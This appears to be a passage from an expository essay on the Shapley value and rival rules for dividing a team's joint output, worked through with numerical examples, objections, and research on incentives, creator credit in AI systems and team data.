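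Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016), in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, describe Roger Myerson's 1980 result that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing the whole output, for a team and all its smaller groups, under which any two people gain equally from each other's presence. Without Cho, Ann and Ben would share 30, with 20 for Ann and 10 for Ben. Cho's arrival raises each of their shares by 20. If either Ann or Ben were missing, Cho would get nothing, so each of them also raises her share by 20. Her own share of 20 and the 40 she adds to the others' shares total 60, which is her full marginal contribution. These equal gains are a good reason to use the rule even for someone who finds the imaginary orders unconvincing.

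### Young's axioms

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that the proof does not need additivity. He kept efficiency and symmetry, and replaced the other two axioms with the requirement that a person's share never falls if none of their marginal contributions to any group falls. So if a person's marginal contributions are the same under two lists of coalition values, their share must be the same under both. His proof uses only this consequence of the new axiom.

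The example shows how the argument works:

1. Cho adds 60 when both of the others are present, and nothing otherwise. She would add the same amounts in a team with output 60abc. All three members of that team are interchangeable, so she would receive 20 there, and she must therefore receive 20 here.
2. Ben adds the same amounts as he would in a team with output 20ab + 60abc. In that team Cho still receives 20, and Ann and Ben are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 60. Ben therefore receives 30.
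3. Ann receives the rest, which is 90 − 20 − 30 = 40.

Under Young's requirement, Ann's income from a novel she writes alone cannot change what Ben and Cho receive, whereas it did when the team scaled marginal contributions down in proportion. The requirement also means that nobody loses credit by becoming more useful. The magazine writer lost pay by learning to work better with the photographer, because the owner wanted to strengthen other people's incentives, but the writer's Shapley value would have risen. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, argued that this property makes the Shapley value suitable where coalition values change over time, for example when several users share the costs of a project.

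### The core

A team might also ask whether a division gives any members a reason to leave. The *core* is the set of divisions of the whole output under which every group receives at least what it could produce on its own. For Ann's team, this means nobody receives a negative amount, Ann gets at least 10, and Ann and Ben together get at least 30, which leaves at most 60 for Cho. The Shapley value of 40, 30 and 20 meets these conditions.

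Shapley proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965) that the value always lies in the core if the output function is supermodular. Game theorists call games with supermodular output functions *convex*. He published the result in a journal in 1971.

The proof starts by giving each person credit for what they add when the team forms in one particular order. When Ann or Ben joins, the team already includes whichever of the two came earlier, and perhaps Cho as well. In a supermodular game, each person adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. So Ann and Ben each receive at least what they would have added if the pair had formed alone in the same order, and together they receive at least the pair's value. The same argument applies to any group, so every order produces a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions, so it also gives every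 group at least its value and is in the core.

When contributors are complements, the core can be very wide, because people who produce little apart have little reason to leave. Ann's team could stay together with a division of 90, 0 and 0, or one of 10, 20 and 60. Both divisions are corners of the team's core. The Shapley value is the average of the corners, with each corner counted once for every order of joining that produces it.

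When contributors are substitutes, the Shapley value can fall outside the core. In the example with substitute peasants, the landlord and any three peasants together received 91.25 sacks, but they could harvest 95 without the fourth. A division is stable only if each peasant gets at most 5 sacks, the amount the fourth adds to the harvest.

Shapley defended the value in cases like this with an example about gloves. Three people own one right glove each and two own one left glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. In the core, the owners of left gloves take both dollars, because right gloves are in oversupply. The Shapley value gives about 23 cents to each owner of a right glove and 65 cents to each owner of a left one. Shapley pointed out that two owners of right gloves could threaten to withdraw, making right gloves scarce. Unlike the core, the value gives some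 weight to this power. Whether it should count depends on whether the owners could act together.

Supermodularity is sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to lie in the core. *The Shapley value and average convex games* (1993) identifies wider classes of games in which it does. For example, suppose three people can produce 100 together, any two can produce 60 and nobody can produce anything alone. The third person adds 40, less than the 60 the second adds, so the game is not supermodular. But the Shapley value gives each person a third of the output, so every pair gets about 67, more than the 60 it could produce by itself.

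If one group becomes more productive and every other group's value stays the same, no member of that group loses under the Shapley value. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) proves that with four or more people, no rule that always picks a division in the core can guarantee this. A team may therefore have to choose between guaranteeing a stable division and guaranteeing that members don't lose when their group improves.

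### Objections to efficiency and the null player axiom

Efficiency is a natural requirement only if there is something to divide. Dubey, Neyman and Weber drop it in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* to study rules that describe a person's prospects in a given role. The best-known rule of this kind, the *Banzhaf value*, averages a person's marginal contributions over all groups of the other people instead of all orders. Giménez and Puente note that it equals the partial derivatives of the multilinear function when every input is one half. For Ann, Ben and Cho it is 35, 25 and 15, a total of 75. These figures measure how much each person's presence matters if each of the others is equally likely to be present or absent. But they leave 15 of the 90 unassigned, so they can't be used to divide all the money.

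Some people reject the null player axiom because they would give something even to a member who adds nothing. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2022) had impartial observers divide money among people who complemented or substituted for one another, which determined what each group could achieve. A mixture of equal shares and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. If the mixture were half and half, someone who joined Ann's team and did nothing would receive $11,250. There may be good reasons to share income this way, such as solidarity or a dislike of large gaps, but they are not evidence that the person produced anything.

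The null player axiom applies only to someone who adds nothing to any team they could join. The fifth rescuer on Parfit's platform adds nothing to a team of four but would save a hundred people by joining a team of three, so the fifth rescuer is not a null player. The Shapley value gives each of the five rescuers credit for saving twenty people.

### Equal treatment when efforts differ

Coalition values do not include effort, so two people can be interchangeable under the symmetry axiom even if one works much harder. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, give the example of two people who can make a profit only together. The Shapley value gives each of them half, which seems wrong if the project needs more effort from one, or if one represents a large group and the other a small one.

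Shapley had also introduced the *weighted Shapley value*, which divides each dividend in proportion to fixed weights. Suppose Ann worked for two months, Ben for three and Cho for one, and the team uses these months as weights. Ann and Ben then split their 20 into 8 and 12, and all three split the 60 into 20, 30 and 10. With her own dividend of 10, Ann gets 38, while Ben gets 42 and Cho 10. The shares are the same as if Ben were three people who each did an indispensable part of the drawing, Ann were two people and Cho one.

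Kalai and Samet replace symmetry with a condition on partners who are useful to others only if all of them take part, such as two people who each know half of the combination to a safe. Each partner's share must equal what they would get if the partners first received their joint share and then divided it as a separate project. Kalai and Samet point out that anyone who accepts their axioms has to use a weighted value, but the axioms do not determine the weights.

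Béal and colleagues cite a proof that the core of a supermodular game consists exactly of its weighted Shapley values, if weights of zero are allowed. Changing only the weights can therefore move Cho's share anywhere between 0 and 60.

The meaning of a weight is also unclear. Kalai and Samet suggest basing weights on factors such as bargaining ability, but Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, notes that weights have been well known not to measure bargaining power since Owen's work in 1968. A larger weight can reduce a contributor's share, as it does for the two architects. Their designs are worth 100 and 90, and the town can build only one, so together they have a dividend of −90. With equal weights, the better architect gets 100 − 45 = 55. With twice the other's weight, she bears two thirds of the loss and gets only 40.

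If the aim is to compensate people for effort, a simpler method is to apply the Shapley value to the surplus instead of the output. The illustrated book had a surplus of 30 thousand dollars, the text alone 10 thousand, and the drawings alone nothing. The Shapley value gives 20 thousand to the writer and 10 thousand to the illustrator. If each also recovers the cost of their effort, the writer receives 40 thousand and the illustrator 80 thousand. Both then gain by taking part, whereas they did not both gain under Shapley shares of the revenue. But this method works only if the partners can verify each other's costs, which they usually cannot do when effort is hidden.

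Béal and colleagues take the weights from the coalition values. Their *proportional Shapley value* divides each coalition's dividend in proportion to what its members could produce alone. Suppose one farmer owns a quarter of a field and another owns the rest. One person can harvest 40 sacks from the whole field and two can harvest 100, and the harvest from part of the field is proportional to its area. Working alone on their own land, the farmers would harvest 10 and 30 sacks. Working together adds 60 sacks, which the proportional value divides into 15 and 45, giving totals of 25 and 75. These totals are in proportion to the land each farmer owns, and they adjust if one sells land to the other.

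But this division doesn't reflect the fact that the two farmers work equally hard. The ordinary Shapley value gives them 40 and 60 sacks, a compromise between dividing by land and dividing by labour, as Shapley said of a similar case. The proportional value is also undefined for Ann's team, because Ben and Cho produce nothing alone.

### Objections to additivity

Additivity prevents income from unrelated work from changing how the farmers divide their harvest, but the proportional value is not additive. Suppose the farming is unchanged, but the smaller farmer also weaves baskets at home and earns the equivalent of 20 sacks. Alone, each farmer would now produce 30 sacks' worth, and together they would produce 120, so the proportional value gives each of them 60. The baskets are worth only 20 sacks, but they raise the smaller farmer's share by 35 and reduce the other's by 15.

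A common objection to additivity is that people may care about their total income from several projects. If Ann earns a lot from one project, the others might think it fair to give her less of the next. This is a reason to redistribute money, but it should not change her credit for the second project, because what she contributed to it does not depend on how much the first one paid.

Another objection is that the proof splits a single computer game into projects worth 10, 20 and 60, although nobody could carry out the third without the other two. It is unclear why a principle about separate projects should apply to parts that cannot exist separately. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989), Neyman partly answered this objection by proving that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the game's own *subgames*, which are the same game with some members unable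 to contribute. The project worth 20, for instance, is the game without Cho minus the game without Ben and Cho. This removes the need to compare Ann's team with unrelated teams, but the parts remain artificial. The results of Young and Myerson are a better answer because they give the same shares without assuming additivity.

Additivity is harder to defend if the Shapley value is meant to be the price someone would accept for their place in the team. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, proved that the value equals this price only for people who are neutral towards both ordinary risk, such as a lottery, and *strategic risk*, which comes from not knowing how the bargaining will turn out. Ben might sensibly sell his place for 25 thousand dollars before the team agrees on a division if he fears ending up with less than 30 thousand. His caution lowers the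 price he would accept without changing how much his drawings added to the game.

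## Where the Shapley value fits collaborative work badly

To apply the Shapley value, a team has to know what each smaller group would have produced and decide who counts as one contributor. The shares can depend heavily on both. Complementarity between contributors makes both tasks harder and also makes the value a weak basis for pay.

### Paying people their Shapley value

In a multilinear output function, each group's term disappears if any of its members stays away, and the other terms stay the same. For any given efforts, then, each term is its group's dividend. The Shapley value gives each member of a group an equal part of the dividend, a formula that Besner (2022), in *The grand dividends value*, traces to the economist John Harsanyi. Person i's pay is therefore

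φᵢ(x) = Σ_{S containing i} (d(S)/|S|) · ∏_{j in S} xⱼ.

If person i works a little harder, every term that includes i grows in proportion. Person i keeps all of the increase in their solo term, half in a term that needs two people, and 1/m in a term that needs m people. When Ann, Ben and Cho all work fully on their computer game, another unit of Ann's effort adds 90 to output and 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 to her pay. Ben keeps 30 of the 80 he adds, and Cho keeps 20 of the 60 she adds.

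If no dividend is negative, the Shapley value lets everyone in a team of n keep at least 1/n of what they add, so incentives are at least as strong as under equal fixed shares. For a pure product, the only term needs all n people, so the Shapley value gives equal shares. The earlier results for equal shares of a product therefore apply, and a project whose effort costs rise with the square of effort goes ahead only if it is worth at least twice what it costs.

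Negative dividends cause the opposite problem. Suppose two engineers are each certain to find the same fault by working fully. If one is already doing so, the other adds nothing to output by searching too, but her pay rises from nothing to half the value of the repair.

Unless output is a pure product of the contributions, the team also has to observe effort to calculate the Shapley value. Suppose the game earns 50 thousand dollars instead of 90. If Ben did half of his drawings, the Shapley values are 25 for Ann, 15 for Ben and 10 for Cho. If Cho did a third of the marketing, the game also earns 50, but the values are 26.7, 16.7 and 6.7. *Measuring and Decomposing the Distance to the Shapley Wage Function* (Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji, 2016) therefore defines the Shapley value as a wage that depends on everyone's hours as well as on output. But a firm that can verify hours or effort can pay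 for them directly, and has less need to use a share of the output as an incentive.

Even when effort is observed, Shapley payments can end a project that fixed shares would keep going. Suppose full effort costs Ann 15, Ben 15 and Cho 30, which leaves a surplus of 30. Cho would receive 20, so she stops. Ben would then receive 10 of the remaining 30, so he stops too, and Ann will not spend 15 to earn 10 alone. Fixed shares of 20, 20 and 60 per cent would keep all three at work if each expects the others to work, because each would lose more by stopping (18, 16 and 36) than the effort costs. Cho's share is large because her effort costs the most, so it is a poor measure of her credit.

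### Investment and the choice of method

People who never agreed to use the Shapley value may still end up with something like it when they bargain. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) study people who invest in skills first and negotiate over the proceeds later. They can see what the others have learned but could not prove it in court, so they cannot write a contract about it in advance. Hart and Moore assume that the later bargaining gives each person their Shapley value.

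Hart and Moore prove that everyone invests too little when the gains are divided by the Shapley value, provided that each person's investment is worth more when more people and equipment are present. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which people could join, and people receive the full return on their investment only in the orders where they join last. In every other order, part of the return goes to someone who joins later. Hart and Moore add that their main results hold under several other ways of dividing the gains, so the problem is not specific to the Shapley value.

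"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" gives an example in which a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. He would get a third of the gain, or 80, so he does not learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, anyone can replace the skipper, so the chef gets half, or 120, and learns. If the skipper can also make a useful investment, the tycoon should still own the yacht even though he invests nothing, because the chef and the skipper both need him anyway. A team can therefore reduce underinvestment by changing who controls the equipment.

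Credit can also distort the choice of method. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider a creator who can reach the same result in several ways, some more valuable to the community than others. Suppose a programmer can build a feature with someone else's software library, which makes it worth 100, or write her own version, which is worth 1. In the case they use for their proof, the library's author accounts for all the value of the better method, so the programmer gets 1 for writing her own version and nothing for using the library.

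Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this happens under every rule that never gives negative credit, divides the whole value, gives nothing to people who could add nothing by any method, and satisfies a condition weaker than additivity. Roughly, the last condition requires that overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when considered together. The proof shows that such rules must ignore methods the creator did not use, so they cannot penalize the programmer for passing over the library.

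The example is extreme, since the feature would apparently exist without the programmer. If the library is instead useless until she installs it, using it earns her 50. But if her own version is worth 60, she would still rather write it, and the community loses 40. This is the same weakness as before, because she bears the whole effect of her choice on her solo work but only half of its effect on joint work.

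Doron-Arad and Mossel propose one rule that divides the value equally among everyone who could have contributed by some method. The programmer would then get 50 for using the library and 30 for writing her own version. She would choose the library because, as with a fixed share, her fraction of the value is the same whatever she does. But if she wrote her own version, the library's author would also get 30, even though that version did not use the library.

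The best reply to all these objections is that a team can use one rule for credit and another for pay. That works for Ann's team, but not where credit itself is the reward, as it largely is in science. A researcher who gets less recognition for building on other people's work has a reason to start from scratch.

### The output of teams that never worked

A team of n people has 2ⁿ possible groups, and normally only one of them has ever worked on the project. That leaves six non-empty groups whose output has to be guessed for a team of three, and over a million for a team of twenty.

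The usual way to handle the large number of groups is to draw orders of joining at random, work out what each person adds in each order and average the results. The estimates always add up to the full output because the credits in each order do. Ann's additions in the six possible orders have a standard deviation of about 36 thousand dollars, so an estimate of her credit from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 3.6 thousand dollars, and one from 10,000 orders by about 0.36 thousand.

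The number of random orders needed to estimate one person's share does not depend directly on the size of the team. If nobody ever reduces output, each addition lies between zero and the full output. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then shows that 738 orders are enough to estimate the share to within 5 per cent of the full output, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In a team of twenty, that takes at most about 1,500 group values instead of a million.

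Shapley values can be estimated by sampling the orders in which people could join the team. An estimate accurate to within 5 per cent of output is less useful when contributors are complements. If all twenty people are essential, each person's share is itself only 5 per cent of output. A person adds something only when they join last, which happens in one order in twenty. With 738 sampled orders, the typical error is about 16 per cent of the share, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 190,000 orders. Sampling is unnecessary when output is a pure product, because the answer is an equal split, but a team with several large essential groups inside it has the same difficulty. If the team knows the form of its output function, it can avoid sampling. For example, a function with only individual and pair terms has 210 coefficients for twenty people.

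Sampling cannot correct wrong guesses about what each group would produce. Ann and Ben believe they could sell the game for 30 without Cho's marketing. If the true figure is 42, Cho's share should be 16 instead of 20, and Ann and Ben should each get 2 more. Cho has a reason to doubt the higher figure, and Ann and Ben have a reason to believe it. They could find out only by releasing the game without marketing, which would mean giving up the marketed release.

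The Shapley value can change greatly when an evaluator misjudges only a few groups. In an example adapted from *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026), ten people can together produce the whole output, and ten others add nothing. An evaluator wrongly believes that the second ten could also produce it on their own. This error affects only about one in a thousand of the possible groups, those that contain all of the second ten but not all of the first. Yet it halves the Shapley value of each of the first ten and gives the other half of the credit to people who contributed nothing.

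### People who were never needed

Suppose one person owns a right glove, two others own a left glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The Shapley value gives each person the average of what they add over all the orders in which the three could join. The owner of the right glove adds a dollar unless she joins first, so she gets 2/3 of a dollar. The owner of a left glove adds a dollar only by joining after her and before the other left-glove owner, which happens in one order in six. Each of them therefore gets 1/6 of a dollar, though only one left glove is sold. The core gives the whole dollar to the owner of the right glove, because if either of the others got anything, she and the third person could leave and split the dollar so that both did better.

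*Worked Examples of Shapley Values*, a blog post, describes a factory with ten work stations where each worker can produce 500 dollars of profit a day. With ten workers, the Shapley value gives 250 dollars to each of them and 2,500 to the owner. With eleven workers, one has nothing to do, but all eleven get 208.33 dollars and the owner gets 2,708.33. Together, the ten who work lose about 417 dollars, half to the idle worker and half to the owner.

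A reader of the post suggested that the idle worker is paid for not undercutting the others. Another replied that bargaining could lead to many other results, and that the owner might well drive wages down to almost nothing. Both readers treated the figures as the outcome of bargaining, and the figures do make sense as a rough guide to bargaining power, since a firm with a queue of applicants is in a stronger position than one without.

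A second defence is that spare people are a form of insurance. If each left glove is available only nine times in ten, a pair is possible 90 per cent of the time with one left glove and 99 per cent with two, so the second glove adds 9 cents on average. The team should count this contribution by using expected output as each group's value. The insurance argument does not support the figure of 1/6, which is calculated as if every glove were always available.

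Neither defence shows that the owner of the unused glove helped to produce the dollar. To find out who produced it, we can apply the Shapley value to the pair that was actually sold, which gives the owners of those two gloves half each. This happens in the framework of Doron-Arad and Mossel, where credit depends only on the method actually used. But the two left gloves are identical, so a coin toss may have decided which of their owners gets 50 cents and which gets nothing. Before the toss, each of them could expect 25 cents, compared with a Shapley value of 17, and the owner of the right glove could expect 50, compared with 67.

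Credit for the result and payment for being available seem best treated separately. A substitute whom the team never used deserves no credit for the result, but one who gave up other work to be available has a good claim to payment for that. The payment should depend on what they gave up and how much their availability reduced the team's risk.

### Who counts as one contributor

If three people are all essential to a project, the Shapley value gives each a third. If one of them sets up a separate company for half of her work, and the project needs both halves, there are now four essential contributors and each receives a quarter. She and her company together receive half, though the work hasn't changed. Similarly, if Cho's marketing needed both a writer and an advertising buyer, the 60 that depends on everyone would be divided four ways. The two marketers would get 30 together, compared with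 20 for Cho alone, and Ann and Ben would lose 5 each.

Hart and Moore find the same effect in a version of the yacht example where the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each useless without the other. The tycoon can also make an investment worth 240, but he needs the agreement of both owners to benefit from it. He would keep a third, or 80. If one person owned the whole yacht, the tycoon would keep half, or 120, so he would be willing to invest at a higher cost. Hart and Moore conclude that the same person should own assets that are highly complementary.

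Contributors who are substitutes can get more by combining. The two owners of left gloves together get a third of the dollar if they act separately. If they form one company, the company and the owner of the right glove are both essential, so the company gets half. If they stay separate but promise never to sell without each other, all three owners are essential, so the two owners of left gloves together get two thirds.

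The unit of account affects the shares even when nobody tries to manipulate it. A film needs a director and a lead actor, but it also needs electricity, a caterer and the inventor of the camera. If all of these counted as essential, each share would be tiny. One solution is to treat contributors who could be replaced at a known price as costs, not essential members, and divide only what remains, just as the tycoon can hire another skipper. This fails for past contributors such as the inventor, whom nobody can replace after the fact.

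The weighted Shapley value described earlier can undo the effect of a split by giving each half of a person's work half a weight, but the team then has to agree on weights. It is simpler to fix the list of contributors before the work starts and let later changes of legal form affect only how each side divides its own share. This prevents manipulation, but the original list may still be wrong.

### Choosing where to give

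Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, have argued about whether the Shapley value should guide their choices. They usually measure a donor's *counterfactual impact*, or marginal contribution, which is the value of the world with the donor minus its value without. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that counterfactual impact leads to paradoxes when several parties are involved and that Shapley values do better, while admitting to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* went further and called the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases.

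The argument for the Shapley value is persuasive in some situations. Suppose a vaccination programme saves three lives if two donors each give it 5,000 dollars and none if only one does. Either donor could instead save two lives alone with the same money. If each expects the other to support the programme, each calculates that giving to it will save three lives and giving elsewhere will save two. Both therefore support it and save three lives, although they could have saved four by acting separately. The Shapley value credits each donor with 1.5 lives for the programme, so a donor who compares that with two will give elsewhere, and if both do, they save four.

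But if only one of them reasons this way, the programme fails and only two people live, so switching is right only if the other donor switches too. The Shapley value can also mislead someone who knows what others will do. Suppose a clinic needs one gift of 5,000 dollars to save three lives and another donor is almost certain to provide it, while a second project would save one life and has no other support. Dividing the clinic's result equally between the two possible donors credits each with 1.5 lives, more than the second project offers. A donor who follows that figure gives to the clinic, and the person the second project would have saved dies. The comparison fails for the same reason as in Parfit's case of the fifth rescuer.

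A donor who can talk to the others should compare what they could achieve together under each plan. In the first example, one plan saves three lives and the other saves four, so the donors can choose without dividing credit. For a donor who can't talk to the others, marginal contribution is the better guide, as it was for the rescuers. The Shapley value is more useful after the event. If the two donors to the vaccination programme each report that they saved three lives, they claim six when only three people were saved. *Shapley values*, an entry in the EA Forum's online reference work, gives avoiding such double counting as a reason to use the rule. It also recommends using the value to adjust estimates of counterfactual impact when several parties act on them at once. The adjustment is reasonable as a warning sign, since a large gap between the adjusted and unadjusted figures shows that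 a result depends on others, but donors still need a plan.

### Rival rules for Ann, Ben and Cho

Several other rules divide joint output. This table applies them to the 90 thousand dollars from the computer game.

| Rule | Ann | Ben | Cho | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Equal surplus division | 36.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Banzhaf value | 35 | 25 | 15 | 75 |
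| Banzhaf value, scaled up | 42 | 30 | 18 | 90 |
| Grand dividends value | 46.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 90 |
| Core | 10 to 90 | 0 to 80 | 0 to 60 | 90 |

Equal surplus division gives each person what they could produce alone and splits the rest equally. It needs only four numbers, the full output and the three solo values, so it is much easier to apply than the Shapley value. But it ignores that Ann and Ben can earn 30 without Cho, so it treats Ben and Cho alike.

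With complements, the part of the output that the Banzhaf value leaves unassigned grows quickly with the size of the team. If ten people are all essential, each receives only 1/512 of the output, because only one of the 512 groups that the other nine can form includes all nine. The rule therefore assigns less than 2 per cent of the output in total. Scaling the shares up makes them add up to the whole output but, like scaling marginal contributions, lets Ann's income from a novel change what Ben and Cho receive.

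Besner designed the grand dividends value for patents, software and other goods that several groups can use at once. In his example, three companies can produce 0, 1 and 4 on their own. The first and second can make 2 together, the first and third 6, the second and third 9, and all three 18. The Shapley value gives the third company 9. But if it can license the same patents to each of the others in separate ventures, its Shapley shares are 5 and 6, for a total of 11. The grand dividends value gives it 11.3, so it has a reason to join the larger group. This rule makes sense only if overlapping groups can all operate at the same time, and Ann's team would probably find that one version of its game took sales from another.

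Ann and Ben can use the core to show that Cho is asking for too much if she wants more than 60, but the core does not determine how much she should get below that figure.

### Guaranteed shares

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2026), in *Tight Guarantees in the Commons*, instead look for limits on each person's share that depend only on that person's own input and can hold whatever the others do. They prove that when inputs are complements, the tightest possible upper limit is an equal share of what the team would produce if everyone contributed as much as that person.

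Suppose four people each contribute between 1 and 5 units, and output is the product of the four inputs. If one contributes 2 and the others contribute 5 each, output is 250. Four people who each contributed 2 would produce 16, or 4 per person, so the first person can receive at most 4. Serial cost sharing, one rule that respects this limit, gives her 4 and each of the others 82. An equal split gives her 62.5.

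The Shapley value for this team depends on how much an absent person is assumed to contribute. Output is the product of the four inputs, so if an absent person contributes nothing, all four members are essential and the value is again an equal split. If an absent person still contributes the minimum of 1, the member who contributes least gets 39.25 and the others get 70.25 each. The team has to decide which comparison is relevant.

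The upper limit prevents anyone from profiting from colleagues who work harder than they do. This is reasonable when people choose freely how much to contribute, but in this case it gives her little reason to contribute more. If she raises her input from 2 to 3, output rises by 125 but her limit rises by only 16.25, whereas under an equal split her share would rise by 31.25.

Lower limits involve a choice too. One limit guarantees 1.25 to someone who contributes 2, and never leaves anyone with less than 0.25. Another favours people who contribute 5 and guarantees them 156.25. If three people contribute 5 and the fourth contributes 1, output is only 125, so the fourth would have to pay 343.75 to cover the others' guarantees. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also describe compromises between these extremes. All their results require an output function that treats every input alike, so they suit people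 who do the same kind of work better than they suit a team of a programmer, an illustrator and a marketer.

### Paying creators by the core

Harris and colleagues prefer the core for a new version of the credit problem, which is how to divide any payment among creators when an AI system draws on several of them. The system might answer a question by combining several web pages, or make a video that features several people. The value of a group is what the system could have produced from that group's material alone. They argue that the core explicitly protects creators' incentives, because it pays every group at least what it could generate without the others.

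The core is often empty. If two pages each contain the full answer, either could earn the whole payment alone, so no division satisfies both. Harris and colleagues therefore use the *least core*, which minimizes the largest shortfall of any group, and choose the most equal division when several do equally well. In this example, each page gets half the payment and falls short by half. This rule would give each person on Ann's team 30, because an equal split already satisfies every group.

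The method starts with a few groups and finds the best division of credit for those. It then looks for a group that this division gives too little credit, using a language model to suggest candidates. It adds that group to the list and repeats the process, which avoids checking every group. In a test on questions that required information from many web pages, the method came close to the least core with about a tenth as many language model calls as the alternatives.

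The core treats substitutes badly. Suppose an answer needs one fact that only publisher A provides and another that publishers B and C both provide. As in the glove example, the core gives A everything. No group can object, since A and B together already receive the whole payment. But B and C have no reason to keep publishing, and if both stop, the system cannot answer the question. The Shapley value gives them a sixth of the payment each. The core protects groups that could do well without the others, which matters when creators can take their work elsewhere. It does much less for creators whose work the system needs but could get from more than one source.

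### How observers divide joint earnings

At Brown University, de Clippel and Rozen ran three versions of their experiment with impartial observers. In the first, three participants earned objects by answering trivia questions. The objects were worth money only in combination, for example as a pair of shoes or a complete bicycle. The observers, who had no stake in the result, saw what each combination of the three people's objects was worth and decided how to divide the total among them. The three recipients received the amounts that one randomly chosen observer had set in one randomly chosen round.

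In the second version, the recipients got the objects at random instead of earning them. In the third, the observers divided the fee of three imaginary musicians who could play as a duo or a trio. De Clippel and Rozen excluded the 12 of 286 observers who divided money unequally even when the three recipients' positions were identical.

In the mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value that best described the average divisions, the weight on the Shapley value was 37 per cent when recipients had earned the objects, 37 per cent when they had not, and 61 per cent for the musicians. These are three of the results from the first version, in dollars:

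| What the three can earn | Equal split | Shapley value | Core | Observers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for the first person with either or both of the others | 13.3 each | 26.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 40, 0, 0 | 17.7, 11.4, 10.9 |
| 80, 60 or 40 for the three pairs, 90 for all three | 30 each | 40, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 10 | 34.0, 29.0, 26.9 |
| 60 for the first two, with or without the third | 20 each | 30, 30, 0 | nothing for the third | 24.3, 24.4, 11.3 |

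The first row is the glove example multiplied by 40. Observers gave the indispensable person more than the others, but far less than either theory assigns. In the last row, they gave 11 of the 60 dollars to someone who added nothing.

The results do not show that people reason according to the Shapley value. De Clippel and Rozen tested only cases in which nobody could earn anything alone. They prove that, for three such people, every rule that divides the whole amount, treats interchangeable people equally and satisfies additivity is a mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value. In the first two rows of the table, the Shapley value is exactly halfway between an equal split and the core, so a mixture of an equal split and the core, with a small weight on the core, fits the observers' averages there equally well.

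The observers also did not know how hard anyone had worked. They gave the Shapley value the same weight whether recipients had earned their objects or received them by chance, perhaps because observers in the earned version could not tell how difficult the questions were. The experiment does show that impartial people consider both what each group could achieve and how equal the result is. If a team adopts the Shapley value for its pay, some members will probably find it too harsh on whoever contributed least.

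## Inferring individual contributions from team results

An employer or a sports club rarely knows the coalition values that the Shapley value requires, but it may have years of results from teams whose members changed. What it can learn from these results depends on who worked with whom and on whether people's contributions are complements.

### What changing teams reveal

If two people always work together, we cannot tell from their results who contributed what. To separate their contributions, we need results from different combinations of people. *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) gives an example with five people, each of whom adds a fixed amount to any team. Persons 3 and 5 have each worked alone, so their results show what they add. Person 3 has also worked with person 4, and subtracting 3's amount from their joint result gives 4's. In the same way, the result of a team of 2, 4 and 5 gives 2's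 amount, and a project by 1 and 2 then gives 1's. Luck also affects real results, so each step needs many observations.

This method fails if people add more in some teams than in others. Suppose Dora, Eli and Finn would each sell $10,000 of goods alone. Dora and Eli sell $40,000 together, because she is good at finding customers and he is good at closing deals. Either of them sells $20,000 with Finn. A manager has seen only the three pairs at work and assumes that each person adds a fixed amount.

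| Team | Actual sales | Manager's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dora and Eli | 40 | 40 |
| Dora and Finn | 20 | 20 |
| Eli and Finn | 20 | 20 |
| Dora alone | 10 | 20 |
| Eli alone | 10 | 20 |
| Finn alone | 10 | 0 |

The only amounts that fit the three pairs are 20 for Dora, 20 for Eli and 0 for Finn, and they fit perfectly, so the manager has no warning that they are wrong. Dora and Eli each get credit for 10 that depends on having the other as a partner, and Finn appears to contribute nothing. The manager would discover the mistake only by seeing people work alone. The three solo results and three pair results are enough to work out three individual terms and three pair terms.

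Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2020) prove in *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* that if the output function has terms for groups of up to k people, an observer may need results from teams of k different sizes to find all the terms. Results from every possible team at each of k suitable sizes are always enough.

Because every basketball line-up has five players, game results cannot determine the players' Shapley values, however many games are played. In any output function with individual and pair terms, adding 4 to one player's own term and subtracting 1 from each pair term that includes him leaves every line-up's value unchanged, since each line-up he plays in contains four of those pairs. But the change raises his Shapley value by 2, because he bears only half of each pair's loss, and lowers that of each of his four teammates by half a point.

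Yan and colleagues dealt with this by choosing, among the equally good fits, the one with the smallest terms. They used the starting line-ups from 7,380 NBA games over six seasons. On a standard measure of prediction error, where giving each team an even chance scores 0.693, a model that added up the players' individual contributions scored 0.631, and one that also included pair terms scored 0.627. The full model gave high ratings to teams of stars who had never played together in the data, and its Shapley values rose with players' salaries. These checks show that the estimates pick out good players, but they are weak evidence about complementarity, because an additive model might pass them too.

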